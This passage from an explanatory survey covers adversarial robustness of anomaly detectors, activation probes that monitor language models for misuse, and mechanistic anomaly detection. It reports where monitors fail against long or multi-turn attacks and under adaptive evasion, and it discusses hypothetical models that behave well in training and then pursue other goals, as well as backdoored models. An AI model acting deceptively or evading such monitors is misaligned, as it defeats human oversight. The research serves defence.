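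The table shows AUROC for finding defective products with four normal pictures and an attack budget of 8/255. The ordinary attack ignores the defence, while the adaptive one computes gradients through it and averages them over ten random shifts.

| Product photographs | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, ordinary attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
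| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 97.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 89.5% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 76.3% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

The defence lowers clean AUROC by at most 2.4 points here, and the detector stays above chance under the adaptive attack. But on VisA the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than the ordinary one, which an attacker who knows the defence can still use. The adaptive attack was therefore not the strongest possible, and the true worst-case AUROC may be lower on all three collections.

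Most of the improvement in finding defective products comes from restoring the features. Restoration alone gave 78.4% on MVTec-AD under the ordinary attack, while the shifts alone gave 53.7%. The shifts are more useful for locating the defect in the image.

PatchGuard adversarially trains its own Vision Transformer on all the available normal images, so it needs more training data than the detector that uses pretrained features. Under attack, PatchGuard did worse than that detector on MVTec-AD (68.3%) but better on VisA (75.8%) and MPDD (70.6%).

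### Accuracy that rises under attack

Adversarial fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, one such method, TeCoA, lowered it from 64.4% to 39.5% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and achieved only 9.7% accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Test-time defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and process each image as it arrives.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, report a defence whose results seem too good. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, accuracy was 71.1% on unaltered images and 97.7% under attack. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The attack behind the 97.7% must therefore have been far from the strongest.

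The defence, called DBD, makes 31 copies of the image by cropping, compressing, blurring or adding noise, and keeps the 16 with the most confident predictions. For an unaltered image, the copies' features scatter in different directions. For an attacked image, they tend to move the same way, because the modifications partly undo the attack. DBD calculates the average movement $\bar d$ from the original features $f_0$ and replaces them with

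$$\hat f=f_0+c\,\bar d$$

If the copies agree strongly on the direction, DBD treats the image as attacked and sets $c=2.5$; otherwise, it sets $c=1$. Images it treats as attacked therefore move well beyond the average of their copies.

The attack used the correct label of each image and pushed the features away from it, so the direction of the push contains information about that label. Suppose CLIP mistakes an unaltered weasel for a mink. The attack pushes the image even further from "weasel". When DBD reverses that push and overshoots, the image can land on "weasel", which CLIP would not have chosen for the unaltered image.

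Liu and colleagues checked this with an attack that pushes images away from CLIP's own prediction instead of the correct label. Accuracy on six other datasets was 66.8% under this attack, just below the 67.5% on clean images. Reversing this attack's push mostly restores CLIP's original answer, whether or not it was correct.

None of these attacks was adapted to DBD. The adaptive test, run on a collection of object photographs called Caltech101, computed approximate gradients through the whole defence. Accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16 fell to 1.29%, compared with 99.4% under the ordinary attack. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a budget of 1/255, it fell from 98.7% to 50.79%.

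About 81% of the images from the adaptive attack on ViT-B/16 still moved consistently enough for DBD to treat them as attacked. Liu and colleagues conclude that such attacks remain detectable. But this attack was designed only to cause wrong labels, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to make the copies scatter. The experiments measure classification accuracy, not how DBD would affect the detection of new classes.

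### Recognising altered images

Another option is to reject any image that appears to have been tampered with. Ordinary outlier detectors are poor at this when the changes are small. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to fool the classifier. Nine detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered images, compared with the 5% of unaltered images they would flag.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector specifically to catch alterations. It compares an image with a fixed set of general descriptions in seven categories and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. These measure, for example, whether related descriptions get similar scores and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network learns from these numbers to distinguish attacked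 images from unaltered ones.

In tests on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet with three CLIP-style models, the detector recognised attacked images with an AUROC between 91% and 99.95% when it was trained on the same kind of attack. When it was trained only on PGD attacks, its AUROC on other kinds was still at least 90%. The attacks were designed to make CLIP misclassify images, not to evade the detector.

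When the attacks also targeted the detector, its average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances or densities in CLIP's features did worse, averaging from 64.8% to 75.2%. But an AUROC of 79.3% would mean catching only about 31% of attacked images at a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered ones, if the scores of both groups formed bell curves of equal width. Checking four versions of each image took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for MSP.

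A detector of alterations can't replace a detector of new classes, since it should pass an unaltered image of a giraffe even if giraffes are a new class. A system could use both, so an attacker would have to fool both at once. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested how well their detector recognises alterations, so their results don't show how much harder this would make an attack.

### Tests on large models and near outliers

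The main experiments for ALOE, RODEO, AROS, DBD and the response-profile detector don't include SSB-hard or NINCO. Chen and colleagues tested ALOE on CIFAR and traffic signs with a small network trained from scratch. RODEO's tests extend to medical scans, product photographs and 30 ImageNet classes. AROS's tests cover all of ImageNet-1K, but use only far-OOD sets such as textures, scenes and iNaturalist plants.

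The defences that work with current pretrained backbones have been tried on other tasks. Those for DINOv2 were tried on detecting product defects, and those for CLIP on classification or detecting alterations. Khan and Krawczyk also used the small version of DINOv2, which is far smaller than EVA02-L or DINOv3-7B.

The evidence on how well detectors defended against attack identify near outliers therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, AROS had an FPR@95 of 54.2% on unaltered images and 67.8% under attack.

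## What do these failures mean for safety uses of anomaly detection?

Safety researchers wanted reliable anomaly detectors years before large pretrained models nearly solved the CIFAR test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns about systems that make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor looks at the case. A cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted such systems to recognise when they are performing badly, so that they can ask a person for help or act cautiously.

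Asking a person takes time. A car approaching an unfamiliar object can't wait for an answer, so it needs a safe action that is always available, such as slowing down. An OOD detector is also a safety check that depends on a trained model, and Amodei and colleagues warned that such checks may fail silently if the inputs differ too much from the model's training data.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, expected the operators of powerful AI systems to need the same caution as the crews of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. An anomaly detector could warn operators of hazards, switch the system to a fail-safe policy and pass the case to a person. It could also help catch misuse, since people who misuse a system have a reason to try new strategies, which developers find harder to recognise and block than familiar ones. But operators who get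 too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously, which Hendrycks and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

### A million inputs a day

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, and 100 of them are outliers. The table compares two detectors at the usual 95% threshold, with error rates close to those of EVA02-L on NINCO (17%) and Fi-ImageNet-1k (65%).

| | FPR@95 of 17% | FPR@95 of 65% |
|---|---|---|
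| Normal inputs flagged | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Outliers flagged | 83 | 35 |
| Outliers missed | 17 | 65 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.17% | 0.07% |

The better detector catches more than twice as many outliers but saves almost no work, because the threshold alone determines the number of false alarms. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm, checking them all takes about 417 hours a day, which would require 52 people working eight-hour shifts. About one alarm in 600 is real with the better detector, compared with about one in 1,400 with the worse one. Reviewers who see so few real outliers will probably overlook some of them.

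An operator who can check only about a thousand alarms a day has to lower the threshold until the detector accepts 99.9% of normal inputs. FPR@95 doesn't determine how many outliers the detector catches at that threshold, but we can estimate the number by assuming that the scores of normal inputs and outliers form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the better detector catches 31 of the 100 outliers and the worse one catches three. Detectors that look moderately different at the usual threshold can therefore differ much more at one that keeps the number of alarms low enough for people to check.

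The right threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. Fifty thousand false alarms a day may be acceptable if each one only asks the user for another photograph, but a false alarm that stops a car on a motorway is itself a hazard.

A second check can make the first one practical. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the better detector's 50,078 alarms shrink to about 575, of which 75 (13%) are real. This only works if the second check can detect the outliers that the first one flags. Another score computed from the same backbone may well dismiss a fur seal that the first one only just flagged.

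### Broken sensors, rare diseases and adversaries

Detectors do best on accidental far outliers, such as the output of a failed sensor. Even there, some strong detectors accepted plain white images in the NINCO unit tests. Simple rules can catch blank frames and many other sensor faults without a neural network. For example, a program can check whether the measured distance to an object changes faster than is physically possible. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) concludes that such conventional monitoring remains indispensable even in autonomous systems that use machine learning. These rules can't interpret the content of an image, so they complement an OOD detector.

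Natural near outliers are harder. On a scan, a rare disease may resemble a common one as closely as a fur seal resembles a sea lion. The ImageNet benchmark figures show that a good average can hide near-total failure on one class, so a hospital worried about particular rare diseases needs to test its detector on confirmed cases of each. It can also use some of those cases as training examples, which helped greatly on the CIFAR datasets. The benchmark figures don't predict the error rate in a hospital, because ImageNet contains everyday photographs.

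*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* mentions images from different machines and hospitals as typical distribution shifts. A detector that responds strongly to image style might flag nearly every patient after a hospital buys a new scanner. Doctors would then have to ignore the alarms or recalibrate the detector, and the alarms would do little to identify patients with the rare disease.

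Recognising new classes may not be enough for safe driving. Hendrycks and colleagues list stop signs that are tilted, partly covered, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A new-class detector should accept all of these because they are stop signs, but a car that stops for a sign printed on a shirt has made a mistake. A driving monitor therefore needs to judge whether the planned action is right, which is closer to failure detection than to recognising new classes.

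Average error rates are a poor guide when an adversary chooses the outliers. The adversary can search for inputs the detector accepts, and may not need to alter any pixels if an ordinary photograph of a fur seal already passes. Repeated attempts also help the adversary. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten will pass. Blocking users after their first alarm would prevent retries, but the usual threshold would also block one in twenty honest users on their first input. When attackers can compute pixel changes, detectors that are nearly perfect on unaltered outliers can perform worse than chance.

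### Probes on a language model's activations

Many of the systems that developers now want to monitor are language models. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations are the counterpart of an image backbone's features. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, for example to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack. It needs very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some developers already use probes to monitor for misuse in production.

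A probe usually learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, so it resembles outlier exposure more than MSP and can fail in a similar way. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections.

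Those two collections contain only harmful prompts, so the figures depend on where the threshold lies. The probes might still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a different threshold might have recovered some of the loss. However, another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the probes had learned how the harmful collections were worded, much as image detectors can learn what one outlier dataset looks like. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the share fell to between 0% and 17% in the combinations they tested.

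Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had a more practical aim. They developed probes to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini models, trained them on short prompts and conversations, and tested them on several kinds of input. The table shows some of the results. The last row gives results for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it directly.

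| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Probe with moving windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The first two probes were reasonable on short prompts and nearly useless on very long ones. The linear probe failed because it averages token scores. If 20 tokens in a long prompt score 5 and the other 99,980 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The third probe instead computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, which in this example is 5.

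Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains many windows and one of them may score high by chance. A related probe that used the highest individual token scores missed none of the very long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The moving-window probe flagged only 1.2% of those ordinary prompts.

When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. With 100 short attacks among a million prompts, the probe with moving windows would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so 1.3% of its alarms would be real. This share is far better than in the image example, but there would still be too many alarms for people to review. The researchers therefore combined the probe with a language model, which decides the cases the probe is uncertain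 about. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

Probes also depended heavily on their training data in other recent tests. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 63.0% on another set. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 75.3%. The same change made almost no difference for probes transferred between two collections of unsafe prompts (77.9% against 78.3%).

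*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) examines how many synthetic training examples a probe needs. With detailed descriptions of the expected inputs, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few points for detecting harmful or high-stakes prompts, but by up to 21 points for a third concept. A developer can't assume that a training set large enough for one monitor will be large enough for another.

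### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Probes need examples of the behaviour they should catch. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to work without such examples by checking whether a model produced an output in its usual way. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model represents internally but doesn't output.

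Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. In all the trusted training cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is still there. Later, a thief swaps it for a convincing fake, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. The prediction looks normal, but the reason for it has changed. The proposal is to find an explanation of the model's predictions on the trusted cases, then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case.

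Detecting abnormal processing differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model can process an unfamiliar input normally and a familiar-looking one abnormally. The hope is to catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then acts on other goals once in use. Operators could shut it down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm. Christiano acknowledged that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

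He also acknowledged that researchers had no adequate definition of "explanation", and the Alignment Research Center still lists formal explanations of neural networks as its research topic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related gap, which is that existing tools can show which learned features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are. Even with a good definition, the detector may raise false alarms about harmless changes. If the owner installs a new kind of lock, for example, the diamond may stay in the vault for a reason that never occurred in training.

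EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested simpler methods on two language models with a deliberate flaw (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). It trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob. The main detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate the two behaviours on hard questions with new names. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on four tasks, followed by the best AUROC.

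| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% / 100% | 93.2% / 100% |
| Squaring | 96.2% / 97.6% | 97.1% / 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% / 98.7% | 49.4% / 58.1% |
| Sentiment | 48.8% / 76.0% | 52.8% / 74.1% |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic and inconsistently elsewhere. Llama's result on city populations is especially discouraging because the model had learned both behaviours. An accidental imbalance in the data may have contributed, since the correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions and never "true" for the hard ones with Alice-like names. But the detectors got good results with Mistral despite the same imbalance.

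Johnston and colleagues found that success depended largely on how far apart the two behaviours lay in the activations. They measured this as

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' averages and the denominator is the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This fits the earlier calculation with 768 features, where the ratio is roughly 0.012 and AUROC was barely above chance.

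The methods that examined how activations affect the answer were no more reliable than scores computed from activations alone, such as the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI concluded in *mad research update 2* that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that the group's methods would not reliably detect, and said it was giving this work lower priority.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report better results with a different kind of evidence. They make many small random changes to the model's weights $w$ and record how its loss changes on a new input $x$ and on trusted examples $z_i$. If the model handles two inputs through the same mechanism, the same weight changes should help or hurt both. The basic score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples:

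$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\!\left(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, so the method needs no correct label for the new input. On language models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on), the method consistently reached an AUROC of at least 98%.

Backdoors are a favourable test because their designers add a separate behaviour that leaves normal performance intact. Near outliers may be the opposite case, because a classifier can work normally and still give a wrong answer. If an image classifier labels a fur seal "sea lion" using the same features it uses for sea lions, the correlation should be high and the image should pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues have preliminary evidence that their score can detect unfamiliar images, but it is still unclear how well the score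 handles close lookalikes.

### How far do the image results carry over?

The best argument for the comparison is that the methods overlap. The Mahalanobis distance works the same way on image features and language-model activations, and in both cases it can detect only differences that the network represents strongly enough. Some experimental problems recur too. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, the first version of its quirky task used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 95%. The detector could have succeeded by distinguishing the names. Adding more names made several of the tasks harder, just as removing differences in image source made OOD benchmarks harder. The best detector also varies with the model in both fields.

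There are also good reasons for caution in applying these results to safety monitors. A misuse probe looks for a category that its developers can describe and give examples of, while an OOD detector has to recognise anything outside a list of known classes. Large language models also learn from a huge range of text, and predicting the next word benefits from many distinctions that a classifier of a thousand objects doesn't need. These models may therefore contain the information a monitor needs more often. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, so it wouldn't necessarily fail the way an image detector fails on a fur seal.

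The calculation of how tiny pixel changes add up doesn't transfer directly to text either, because text consists of separate tokens. But Lyons Keenan et al. and Kramár et al. both describe deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem for activation monitors.

The image results are most useful for deciding what to test. They suggest testing a probe on prompts from unfamiliar sources and on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and repeating the tests whenever the model changes. But they can't be used to estimate error rates for language models. Even if a detector accepts 65% of mislabelled ImageNet photographs, a probe could miss a larger or smaller share of dangerous prompts.

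### One layer among several, or protection in the worst case?

One view is that pretrained features have made simple detectors good enough to use, as long as there are other safeguards. A detector that misses 17% of outliers still catches most of them and adds little computation. If a second safeguard also misses 17%, and the two fail independently, only about 3% get past both. Kramár and colleagues deployed probes in Gemini even though they expected some attacks to get past them, and Johnston and colleagues think mechanistic anomaly detection may already be useful where the stakes are low. On this view, developers should focus on combining different kinds of checks and handling alarms well.

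Multiplying the two safeguards' error rates assumes that their errors are independent. If both miss the same outliers, the combined miss rate stays at 17%. Two scores computed from one backbone are likely to share many errors, whereas a sensor check and an image detector probably share fewer. A developer can measure the combined rate directly by counting how many test outliers pass both safeguards.

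The other view is that average scores are the wrong measure when a single miss could be disastrous. The Alignment Research Center aims for methods that work in the worst case, and Johnston and colleagues say that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. The worst case can arise even without a human attacker. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) points out that if developers include an anomaly detector in a model's training objective, training will favour behaviour that the detector accepts, whether or not that behaviour is safe. The detector then also has to withstand pressure from training.

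Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on how the detector is used. A photo service that mislabels 17 unfamiliar animals a day can correct the labels later, so a layered system with good average performance is a sensible choice. If a detector is meant to prevent one catastrophic action, catching thousands of harmless outliers doesn't make up for missing that action. For that use, developers should check performance on the worst class and against the strongest known attack before they consider the average.
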